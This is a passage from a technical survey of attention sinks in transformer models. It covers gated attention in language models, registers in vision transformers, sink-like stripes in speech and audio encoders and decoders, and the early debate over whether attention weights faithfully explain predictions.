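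They also trained dense models of 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, with and without a gate, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The gains were smaller. Perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, MMLU rose from 59.10 to 59.61, and GSM8K rose from 69.07 to 70.20. Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a deeper 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to train without a gate and trained normally with one.

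The largest difference appeared on long texts. After additional training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the two models scored almost the same at that length (79.50 without a gate and 79.77 with one) on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the position encoding to handle 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the ungated model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. They suggest that a sink depends on the position encoding it was trained with but a gate does not, though they give no theory for this. Alibaba has since used the gate in its Qwen3-Next models, and researchers have tried gating in the speech recogniser Whisper.

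### Why does gating suppress sinks?

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, from November 2026, analyses the gate's effect on both outputs and gradients. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs all contain some multiple of the sink's value vector. This shared component has one direction *u* and a strength $c_i$ for each token, scaled so that the squares of the strengths sum to 1. If $G_i$ is the gate for token *i*, the fraction of the component's energy that remains after gating is

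$$\alpha = \sum_i c_i^2\,\|G_i \odot u\|^2 \le 1$$

If every gate value is 0.2, α is 0.04. But the same inequality holds for any shared component, because no gate value exceeds 1, so it doesn't show that the gate acts on sinks in particular. The paper measured this in a gated Qwen model of about a billion parameters. Directions closely aligned with the sink kept 4.7% of their energy, and other directions kept 4.4%. When the researchers rescaled each entry of the output to the same variance across tokens, the sink directions kept 74.0% and the others 94.5%. The gate thus weakens sink directions more than others relative to the variation that remains, but not in absolute terms.

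As mentioned earlier, the gate also weakens the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector. If $\delta_i$ is the gradient at the gated output of token *i*, this is

$$\nabla_{v_1} = \sum_i A_{i1}\, G_i \odot \delta_i$$

To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the attention weights and the gradients $\delta_i$ fixed and computed the sum with and without the gate. The gate made the sum much smaller at every layer. In Pythia-410M without a gate, the gradient at the first token's value was 25.4 times the average for other tokens; with a gate, it was 5.7 times the average. The first token's average share of attention fell from 0.084 to 0.013.

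The weaker gradient doesn't directly explain why the attention weights move away from the first token. A simpler explanation is that learning a sink has no benefit for a head that can close its gate. The result with the gate that can't fall below 0.5 supports this. The two effects could also reinforce each other during training.

### Registers in image models

In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large image transformers had a few patches with unusually large hidden states, mostly in plain background. These patches drew strong attention from the class token, a special token that represents the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using them to store information about the whole image, and added a few learned tokens called registers for this purpose. With four registers, the input becomes

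$$[\,x_{\mathrm{class}},\; r_1,\; r_2,\; r_3,\; r_4,\; x_1,\; \ldots,\; x_N\,]$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the image patches. The large hidden states move to the registers, along with most of the sinks, as noted above.

Registers originally required training a model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a trained model. In OpenCLIP, an image model trained with captions, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently high activations on the affected patches. They added a blank token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The large hidden states moved to the new token, and classification accuracy without further training stayed at 71.3%. When they set the neurons to zero without adding a token, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model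 still needed the large hidden state, though not on a patch.

Not every image model has the problem. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found no such patches in DINO, an older model from Meta, or in the smallest DINOv2 model. They did find them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, so a model doesn't have to be large to have them, contrary to what Darcet and colleagues had suggested. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, they also found patches that received a great deal of attention without having a large hidden state, two properties that the earlier work had treated as one.

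Baxevanakis and colleagues could compare released models with and without registers only in the DINOv2 family. Registers raised ImageNet accuracy at all four model sizes, by 0.38 to 0.68 percentage points. The smallest model gained 0.50 points even though it had no large hidden states to move from patches into registers. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that a model needed registers to deal with patches that have large hidden states.

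### Easier to read, but more faithful?

Attention maps became easier to read in several of these models. Registers removed the bright background spots from DINOv2's maps. With softpick, at least 95% of the entries that could be nonzero are exactly zero, and the rest stand out clearly. Jiang and colleagues used attention-based methods to locate objects and found that their added register raised the rate of correct localisation by up to 20 percentage points.

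That result shows better agreement with where people say the object is. It doesn't show that the map explains the model's output more faithfully, which would require testing whether the output depends on the highlighted patches. The register is a reason for caution, because adding it makes the map look much cleaner but barely changes how well the model classifies images. The class token now gives much of its attention to the register, which holds information about the whole image and doesn't appear in a picture of the patches.

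Gating can make an attention map more misleading. In an ordinary model, a bright stripe at the first token suggests that a head is inactive. In a gated model, an inactive head can spread its weight over meaningful words while its gate removes nearly all of the output. If a token gets a weight of 0.6 and the gate is 0.05, only 0.03 of its value reaches the next step. Readers can see this only if they multiply the weights by the gate. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator instead leaves the missing weight visible in the map, because each row sums to less than 1.

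### Are sinks needed?

A transformer clearly doesn't need a sink on the first token to model language well, at least at sizes up to 15 billion parameters. However, heads seem to need some way to add almost nothing. This agrees with Ran-Milo's theorem, under which a sink is necessary only when the weights must sum to 1 and nothing else can cancel the output. It also fits the failure of gates that can't close.

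It is less certain that any of these language models is entirely free of sinks. Gu and colleagues, Zuhri and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all measured attention to the first token, so they could have missed sinks elsewhere. Sinks that serve another purpose may also remain, like the broadcast sinks that became more common in the gated image models described above.

There is also little evidence that ordinary sinks do much harm on texts no longer than those a model was trained on. The practical reasons to remove them are more stable training, smaller activations and better performance on longer texts.

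## Where do sinks appear in speech and audio models?

Speech and audio models also have attention sinks, but researchers have measured them far less than in text models. The clearest cases are in the parts of these models that generate text. The decoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a sink on a marker token, and so does a language model trained to transcribe speech. In audio encoders, attention maps often contain bright vertical stripes. At least some of these stripes follow particular sounds or silence, and hardly any researchers have tested which ones behave like sinks.

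An audio encoder turns a recording into a sequence of frames and usually applies two-way attention, so the mask gives the first frame no special role. Many speech encoders also have no BOS token or separator. A sink could still form on silence, the edges of the recording or the padding added to a short clip, since the encoder can detect these in most recordings.

### Vertical heads in speech encoders

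Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, sorted the heads of a speech encoder by the shape of their attention maps. Their encoder, Mockingjay, has 12 layers and learns by reconstructing masked stretches of a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is over time. They computed three scores for each head in every recording and averaged them over many recordings:

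$$G = \operatorname{mean}_q H(a_q), \qquad V = -H(\bar{a})$$

$$D = -\frac{1}{T}\,\operatorname{mean}_q \Big(\sum_k a_{qk}\,|k-q|\Big)$$

Here *T* is the number of frames, $a_{qk}$ is the weight that frame *q* gives to frame *k*, $a_q$ is the whole row of weights that frame *q* gives, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of all the rows. *H* is entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one frame and largest when the weight is even. Globalness *G* is high when each frame spreads its attention widely. Verticality *V* is high when all frames attend to the same few places, and diagonality *D* is high when frames attend to their neighbours. For a recording of 100 frames, simple patterns would score as follows:

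| Pattern | G | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame spreads its attention evenly | 4.61 | −4.61 | −0.33 |
| Every frame attends only to itself | 0 | −4.61 | 0 |
| Every frame attends only to frame 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Every frame attends only to frame 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Because the three scores have different scales, Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each and assigned each head to the type on which it ranked highest. They trained three versions of the encoder, masking 3, 6 or 9 frames in a row. The version with the shortest masks had the most diagonal heads, and longer masks produced more global ones. Heads of all three types were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

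To find out what each type of head contributes, Yang and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, by setting all of a head's weights to zero. They then tested how well the encoder's output could be used to reconstruct the spectrogram, classify phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and recognise speakers. Diagonal heads mattered most, and performance on all three tasks dropped sharply once 24 of them were gone. Removing vertical heads hardly affected reconstruction, but it hurt speaker recognition more than removing global heads did. Removing either vertical or global heads improved phoneme classification. Yang and colleagues could remove more than half of the heads without losing performance.

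Deleting a head whose output is close to zero should change very little. Deleting vertical heads made one task harder and another easier, so at least some of them were adding something to the frames, unlike the many heads with a sink that seem to be switched off in language models.

In *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024) repeated the analysis in English and Turkish. Turkish has vowel harmony, where a suffix's vowel depends on earlier vowels in the word, so a Turkish model might need more long-range attention. They used TERA, a relative of Mockingjay with only 3 layers and 36 heads. The Turkish model had clearly more vertical heads, and its average verticality was −5.85, against −6.92 for the English model.

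The averages are hard to interpret because the English recordings were longer. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of frames, so a longer recording raises *G* and lowers *V* even if the heads behave the same way. The two languages differ by 1.07 on both scores, and recordings about three times as long could produce that difference alone. The count of vertical heads should be less sensitive to length if it is based on rankings within each model. But Gopinath and Rodriguez found no sign that the extra vertical heads serve vowel harmony. In both languages, phonemes in the last layer attended mainly to other frames of the same phoneme.

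Their results from removing heads also agreed with the earlier study. The full models classified 71.5% of English frames and 49.9% of Turkish frames correctly, compared with about 39% and 44.6% with no attention heads. Removing vertical heads lowered accuracy slightly or occasionally raised it. Removing only the diagonal heads lowered accuracy to well below that of a model with no attention heads, which again suggests that the remaining heads were affecting the output. The Turkish figures are less reliable because an automatic aligner with noisy timing produced the phoneme labels.

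### A stripe can follow a sound

A vertical head looks like a head with a sink, because in both cases a few columns of the map collect weight from nearly every query. The difference shows only across recordings, since a sink draws attention largely regardless of content, while a head that responds to the sound "s" produces a stripe wherever that sound occurs. The verticality score can't separate the two. In the table above, attention to frame 1 and to frame 50 both score 0, and the score would stay at 0 if the favoured frame were different in every recording.

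Yang and colleagues therefore compared attention with phoneme labels. For each pair of phonemes *m* and *n*, they measured the share $w_{mn}$ of a head's weight that goes from frames of *m* to frames of *n*, and compared it with the share $e_{mn}$ that would follow from how often the pair occurs:

$$r_{mn} = \frac{w_{mn}}{e_{mn}} - 1$$

If "s" makes up 5% of all frames and receives 20% of the weight from every phoneme, each score for "s" is 3. If it receives no weight, each score is −1. Averaging a sound's scores over all attending phonemes shows whether a head focuses on that sound or neglects it, regardless of the query.

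Heads with high verticality focused on particular phonemes. One attended to silence, another to "ch", "j", "s" and "sh". Others avoided silence, or avoided "s" and "sh". Yang and colleagues suspect that heads that avoid silence help with speaker recognition, because they concentrate on frames where someone is speaking. Many stripes in this encoder therefore depend on the content of the frames, unlike ordinary sinks.

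Heads that attend to silence are harder to classify. A silent frame carries little information and occurs in almost every recording, so it could serve the same purpose as a full stop or a separator in a text model. It could also be useful in itself, since pauses mark phrase boundaries. *Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) found that a large fraction of heads in a speech recognition encoder attended to the next phoneme, the previous one or the nearest silence. A head that attends to the nearest silence attends to different pauses from different parts of the recording, so it doesn't send all its weight to one place. The measure also summed the weights over all frames of a phoneme without correcting for its length, which favours long pauses.

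Attention to silence can also consist of many small weights. *Weak-Attention Suppression For Transformer Based Speech Recognition* (2020) removed weak attention weights from a recogniser, and in the first layer this suppressed attention to silence. A strong sink would have survived the removal. To find out whether any silence head uses pauses as a sink, researchers would have to measure the value vectors of the silent frames or check what changes when those vectors are set to zero, and none of these studies did either.

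Music encoders have stripes as well. In *Emergent Musical Properties of a Transformer under Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer encoder on four-second pieces of music, each split into 126 frames with a class token in front. In the third layer, frames attended mostly to their neighbours. In deeper layers, vertical stripes ran across the whole map. Some heads in the ninth and twelfth layers had attention that lined up with note onsets in piano recordings, so these stripes, too, depend on what is in the recording.

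Other heads in speech encoders hardly depend on the input. Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Input-Independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, sorted the attention maps of a six-layer encoder into four types: diagonal, sparse, steadily rising from the beginning of the recording to the end, and steadily falling. They then built a model with 12 attention maps that start from such patterns, change during pre-training and are the same for every recording afterwards. It recognised speakers in 98.4% of recordings, compared with 99.3% for normal attention, and classified 61.6% of phoneme frames correctly, compared with 64.6%. Attention that ignores the input can therefore be useful in a speech encoder, so ignoring the input is not enough to show that a head is idle.

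### Stripes in wav2vec 2.0

*Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization* (Chen and Asgari, 2021) provides the most direct look at possible sinks in a widely used speech encoder. Chen and Asgari plotted the attention maps of wav2vec 2.0 Base, Meta's self-supervised speech encoder, for six recordings and averaged over the heads in each of its 12 layers. Layer 1 had a clear diagonal on an almost even background. Layers 2 to 5 and layer 12 were diagonal. Layers 6 to 11 had vertical lines as well as the diagonal, because some frames received strong attention from every query.

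Chen and Asgari considered these lines abnormal. Most of the attending frames were far from the popular ones, so the lines were unlikely to reflect nearby acoustic context, and it would be odd for every word in a sentence to depend on the same few words. BERT has similar lines on its special tokens, but wav2vec 2.0 has no special tokens in its input. Chen and Asgari also inferred that the popular frames must have unusually large keys, which they took as a possible sign of overfitting. They didn't measure the keys, and a line doesn't require large ones. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the first token's keys are smaller than average, and their direction produces the high scores.

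To test whether the lines do harm, they trained new models in which some layers could attend only to the 30 frames (about 0.6 seconds) on either side. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. "Clean" and "other" are the easier and harder test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. The last two columns give the results with a separate language model that favours likely word sequences.

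| Layers limited to nearby frames | Clean | Other | Clean, with language model | Other, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.94 | 42.66 | 8.33 | 24.82 |
| 2 to 5 | 24.06 | 43.73 | 9.34 | 29.46 |
| 6 to 11 | 19.22 | 39.69 | 7.90 | 27.15 |
| 2 to 12 | 19.10 | 40.54 | 7.49 | 25.41 |
| All | 19.34 | 41.05 | 8.45 | 28.33 |

Limiting attention to a window in the layers with vertical lines helped a great deal without a language model, while doing so in layers 2 to 5 did not. Chen and Asgari conclude that the gain comes mainly from avoiding the abnormal pattern, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. With a language model, limiting attention in layers 6 to 11 raised the error rate on the harder recordings from 24.82% to 27.15%. The window also removes all long-range attention, not just attention to popular frames, and still lets a popular frame dominate among nearby frames.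 The new models were trained on only 100 hours of speech, compared with 960 for the model with the visible lines, so the lines may have been weaker or absent in the baseline model.

Chen and Asgari also don't report what the heavily attended frames were. They could be silence, particular sounds, or the first or last frames. The maps meet part of the definition of a sink, since a few positions receive large weights from nearly all queries, but they don't show whether this happens regardless of content.

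Not every speech encoder leaves room for such lines in its upper layers. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, trained a 12-layer encoder with transcripts from the start and scored how diagonal each head was. For frame *i* of *n*, the score is

$$C_i = 1-\frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\,|i-j|}{\max_j |i-j|}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Attention to the frame itself scores 1. Perfectly even attention scores about 0.56 on average, and attention to the first frame alone scores about 0.31. The average over the four heads was 0.575 in the first layer, close to even attention, and 0.925 in the last.

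All four heads in the last layer scored above 0.9. At that level, a sink on the first or last frame could take at most about 14% of a head's weight. When Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues replaced attention in the top layer with a plain feed-forward layer, the character error rate on read newspaper text fell from 3.5% to 3.4%, so that layer hardly needed attention. In the lower layers, the score doesn't show whether attention is spread evenly or forms a stripe somewhere in the middle of the recording.

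### Whisper's encoder and other gaps in the record

The published evidence on sinks in Whisper's encoder is mostly a few plots. In *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025), Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues plotted how much attention each frame receives in the last layer of the Whisper encoder inside Audio Flamingo 3, a language model for audio. In a ten-second clip, a small minority of frames, often in tight groups, took most of the attention. They think these frames probably hold the most relevant sound. Sinks could produce the same pattern, but they didn't test for sinks.

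In *Speaking Clearly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a middle layer of Whisper's encoder as it processed an utterance in which a speaker counted from one to four and back. When they removed the position vectors, their measure of diagonal dominance fell from 0.031 to 0.005, and attention spread towards the repeated words. Position vectors therefore help keep attention local in this encoder. The researchers tested only this utterance and didn't look for stripes.

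Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings, so a ten-second clip leaves two thirds of the window as padding. The padding frames are nearly identical in every recording, which would make them natural candidates for a sink. Nobody seems to have reported how much weight these frames receive in the encoder's self-attention, or whether the last real frame before the padding behaves unusually.

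There also appear to be no published sink rates for HuBERT or WavLM, two other common self-supervised speech encoders, or for the self-attention in Conformers, which combine attention with convolution. There appear to be none for audio spectrogram transformers either, which split a spectrogram into patches as an image model does. *Token Pruning in Audio Transformers* (2025) used attention to decide which patches these models can discard, but it tested how useful the ranking was and did not test whether any patch was a sink. The results for image models may or may not apply to audio spectrogram transformers.

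### The first frames of a recording

Two studies found that the beginning of a recording has a special role in speech models based on two-way encoders, though neither measured self-attention weights. Mdhaffar, Elleuch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE models*, trained an encoder to turn a spoken sentence into a single vector that represents its meaning. The encoder has 24 Conformer layers. After the last one, a step called attention pooling gives each frame one weight and adds the frames up:

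$$w_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{m=1}^{T}\exp(s_m)}, \qquad e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the encoder's output for frame *t*, $s_t$ is the score that the pooling step gives it and *e* is the vector for the whole sentence. The first five frames make up 0.61% of an average utterance but receive 5.25% of the weight, almost nine times an even share. The average score also rises towards the end, though less. Most of the other peaks fall at the start of content words. Rare words and names such as "immunité" and "Mayotte" get high scores, while common words such as "de" and "et" get negative ones.

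This resembles a sink on the first frames, but attention pooling produces one row of weights for the whole recording, while self-attention produces one for each frame. With only one row, no position can receive weight from many queries. The figures don't show the attention inside the 24 layers.

Mdhaffar and colleagues interpret the initial peak as a place where the encoder captures much of the meaning. That is possible, because two-way attention can bring information from the whole sentence to the first frames before pooling. But the first frames might instead add nearly the same vector to every sentence. Removing them before pooling and comparing the resulting sentence vectors would help separate the two explanations, but Mdhaffar and colleagues did not do this.

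In *XLSR-Transducer*, Kumar, Madikeri and colleagues (2024) tested initial frames in streaming speech recognition, where the system transcribes while someone is still talking. Their encoder, XLSR-53, is a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 that normally sees the whole recording. To make it stream, they divided the audio into chunks and let each frame attend only to its own chunk and earlier ones. All later frames can then attend to the first frames, much as later tokens can attend to the first tokens in a language model.

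During training, every chunk could attend to all earlier audio. This becomes slow during use, so Kumar and colleagues kept only the most recent chunks. They then added the first 1, 4 or 16 frames of the recording, an idea from the sliding-window experiment in language models. The table shows word error rates on recordings of meetings, using chunks of 320 milliseconds (16 frames).

| Earlier chunks kept | No initial frames | 1 initial frame | 4 initial frames | 16 initial frames |
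|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | – | – | – |
| All | 17.7 | – | – | – |

The error rate was 19.7% with one earlier chunk and 16 initial frames, compared with 22.5% with two earlier chunks and no initial frames. Both settings used the same number of frames, so the initial frames helped more than an equal amount of recent audio. They helped about as much as three additional earlier chunks. The benefit was smaller with 640-millisecond chunks, where adding 16 initial frames to one earlier chunk reduced the error rate from 18.1% to 16.3%.

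Kumar and colleagues call the frames they kept attention sinks, but they didn't measure how much attention those frames received. The results also differ from those for Llama 2, whose predictions collapsed without the first tokens and recovered almost completely with a few of them. The speech system degraded moderately, and each additional frame brought some improvement. The beginning of a recording might instead help the model adjust to the speaker or the microphone. Xiao and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for text by replacing the first tokens with line breaks. The equivalent test for speech would replace the first 16 frames with 16 frames of silence or 16 from the middle of the recording.

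### The transcribe token in Whisper's decoder

Whisper's decoder writes the transcript token by token with causal attention. Before the first word, it receives several control tokens, including one that tells it to transcribe the speech instead of translating it. In *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2024) examined the decoder's self-attention in the large version of Whisper. In a head in layer 31, most of the weight went to the transcribe token. That token's value vector had small entries, so the weighted values were close to zero and the head changed the attending tokens very little. A small share of the weight went to other tokens, mainly the word "we", and produced a local change there.

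Researchers have found this same way of switching a head off in text models, and here the small values were checked. Wagner and colleagues illustrate it with one head and one recording. They report similar patterns across all decoder layers and heads but don't give a sink rate. Their finding concerns the decoder's self-attention, so it doesn't show whether a few audio frames act as sinks in cross-attention, which researchers have compared with saliency maps to see which audio a transcript depends on.

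Wagner and colleagues studied sinks because of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits give only 256 levels to cover the full range of values. If the largest value in a layer is 67 and the levels are spaced evenly between −67 and 67, they are about 0.5 apart, and smaller differences are lost. Earlier work on language and image models had traced such extreme values to attention heads that learn to add almost nothing. Training pushes these heads' attention weights outside the sink close to zero by repeatedly increasing the scores that go into softmax, which produces outliers elsewhere in the network.

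To fix this, they added a gate to the output of each attention layer, much like the gates in the text models described above. They trained smaller copies of Whisper to imitate the large one, with 8, 16 or 24 encoder layers and only 2 decoder layers, on about 16,000 hours of English speech. In the copy with 24 encoder layers, the gate reduced the largest value from 66.8 to 44.0 and reduced kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are extreme, from 105.4 to 42.8. The table gives word error rates for that copy before and after quantization to 8 bits.

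| Test set | No gate | No gate, 8-bit | Gate | Gate, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 7.0 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| VoxPopuli | 13.7 | 21.7 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Common Voice | 23.6 | 34.4 | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| TED-LIUM | 13.6 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Fleurs | 17.1 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

The versions with and without a gate were about equally accurate before quantization, but the gated version was clearly better on every test set afterwards. Its advantage shrank in the smallest model, which had fewer outliers to begin with. Quantization raised that model's error rate on the clean LibriSpeech recordings by 3.0 points without a gate and 2.3 points with one.

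The gate clearly helps with outliers, but Wagner and colleagues didn't report how much attention the transcribe token received afterwards. This is hard to predict because they used a single gate for all heads in a layer, which can't close one head while leaving another open. In the large text models of Qiu and colleagues, a gate shared by all heads left a much stronger sink than separate gates for each head. In Whisper, however, the shared gate gave better results than separate ones in preliminary tests.

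### Marker tokens in a language model that hears and sees

Many newer speech systems pass the output of an audio encoder to a language model as part of its input. The language model already has a sink on the BOS token, and training it on speech can add more. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama-AVSR, which transcribes speech from sound, video of the speaker's lips, or both. The system combines Whisper's encoder and a video encoder with Llama 3.2 3B. It averages neighbouring frames to shorten the input, and at a compression of 16, each audio token covers about a third of a second.

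Anand and colleagues found sinks on the BOS token and on later tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the markers that open and close the audio and the video, and parts of the written instruction. In one setting with sound and video, the sinks were at positions 0, 20 and 21. The BOS sink was there before the language model was trained on speech, and the others appeared during that training. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model uses these tokens as anchors because they are present in every training example. This fits the result from the small text models, where a token that never changed took over the sink.

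From layer 2 onwards, the hidden states of these later sinks pointed in almost the same direction as that of the BOS token and had massive activations in the same entries. The hidden states of the other tokens were nearly perpendicular to it. To test whether this direction matters, Anand and colleagues turned the hidden state of each later sink *i* towards its nearest neighbour *f(i)* that was not a sink, without changing its length:

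$$h_i \leftarrow \|h_i\|\,\frac{h_{f(i)}}{\|h_{f(i)}\|}$$

The sinks at positions 20 and 21 disappeared, along with their massive activations. Turning an ordinary token at position 10 towards the BOS token in the same way made it a sink and gave it massive activations.

The result is good evidence that the direction of a token's hidden state makes it a sink in this model. This is close to what one would expect from the architecture, because after normalisation a token that points in the BOS direction gets nearly the same key as the BOS token, apart from the rotation that encodes position. The test doesn't show why training on speech turns the markers in that direction. It also doesn't show that the sinks harm transcription, because Anand and colleagues report no error rates for the rotated model.

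For that question they trained new models with an extra penalty, which they call a decorrelation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,\,l}\,\cos^2\!\left(h_i^{l},\, h_0^{l}\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the transcript. The second is the average squared cosine between the hidden state of the BOS token, $h_0$, and that of each other token *i*, taken over all layers *l* except the first and last. If the hidden states of 2 out of 100 tokens point in the BOS direction and the rest are perpendicular to it, this average is 0.02. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this loss left the BOS sink in place and removed the later ones. The loss adds no computation after training.

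| Input | Compression | Error rate without penalty | Error rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 4 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Audio | 16 | 4.83 | 3.91 |
| Audio | 32 | 12.92 | 11.50 |
| Video | 1 | 25.84 | 25.63 |
| Video | 5 | 45.19 | 34.08 |
| Audio and video | 1 and 1 | 2.26 | 2.22 |
| Audio and video | 4 and 2 | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Audio and video | 16 and 5 | 4.15 | 3.72 |

The penalty made a clear difference only at high compression. Anand and colleagues argue that the later sinks draw attention away from the sound and the lip movements, and that this does more damage when compression leaves few informative tokens.

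The choice of λ may have made the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The paper reports the best result from λ values of 10, 100 and 10,000, without stating which data were used to choose between them. If it was the test data, the penalty had three chances to beat the baseline's single result. Differences of 0.01 to 0.04 points are therefore no evidence of an improvement. The drop from 4.83% to 3.91% is harder to explain this way, and the 11-point drop for video is even harder.

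The gains from the decorrelation loss, if real, may not come from freeing up attention. Anand and colleagues also tried Attention Calibration, a method from text models that reduces the weight on later sinks in selected heads while the model runs. It lowered the error rate only from 12.92% to 12.81% for audio at a compression of 32, and from 4.15% to 4.08% for audio and video, and left the massive activations in place. The decorrelation loss may help mainly by changing the hidden states, or by acting as a general constraint on training. Comparing it with a different penalty of similar strength would help decide this.

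### Attention to the audio tokens themselves

The sinks in Llama-AVSR are on text and marker tokens, not on audio tokens. The broadest evidence on audio tokens comes from *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (Park, Li and Qiu, 2026), which covers thirteen audio language models. For each audio token, Park, Li and Qiu added up the attention it receives from all audio positions, over every layer and head. They then tried to predict how the tokens ranked by this total, using only the encoder's output, before the language model ran. A simple linear formula worked well in eleven of the thirteen models, with rank correlations of at least 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match).

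One strong sink could distort such a ranking, so Park and colleagues repeated the comparison in two models after dropping the sink's column from the attention map. The correlation did not fall. It was 0.82 in Voxtral and 0.77 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so attention among the remaining audio tokens is predictable even without the sink. Position still affects how much attention a token receives, because under causal attention more positions can attend to an early token than to a late one. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the correlation between a token's position and the attention it received was −0.485.

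The same study compared attention in the language model with attention in the audio encoder that feeds it. Across seven models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.31, so the language model often doesn't attend strongly to frames that stand out in the encoder's attention map. In five of the seven models, audio tokens with shorter encoder vectors tended to receive more attention, whereas sinks in text models usually have very large hidden states. However, Park and colleagues measured these vectors where they enter the language model, and its early layers could still enlarge some of them.

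## What did the first tests of attention as explanation show?

In 2019, several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They found that text classifiers often keep the same prediction even when their attention weights change almost completely. So an attention map can't be the only true account of a prediction, but the tests didn't settle whether the weights explain anything. Nearly all of them used small recurrent networks. Much of the dispute that followed was about what counts as an explanation.

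### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that many papers confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never used.

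People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights wouldn't show how it reached its answers.

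### Comparing and changing the weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly tested classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Each word's hidden state can therefore carry information from the whole text. One attention layer then gives each word *t* a single weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the hidden states, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Each text has one row of weights, and the natural explanation is that the words with the largest weights produced the prediction.

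Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They used two such measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on the order of just over two thirds of pairs.

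| Texts and predicted class | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrence | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions on CNN articles, all | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

In the LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with either measure, while the two measures usually agreed better with each other. Agreement was much higher in a simpler model where each hidden state depends only on its own word. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM mixes words before the attention step, so that a weight on a hidden state no longer corresponds to a single word.

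Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including the many words that hardly matter, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that this could lower the scores. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the problem by looking only for the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. They counted how many words a reader would have to check to find it, going in order of attention. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention still missed the words that the model relied on, so noise from irrelevant words can't fully explain the low scores.

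Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should produce different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights α′ that left the prediction nearly the same:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) \le \epsilon$$

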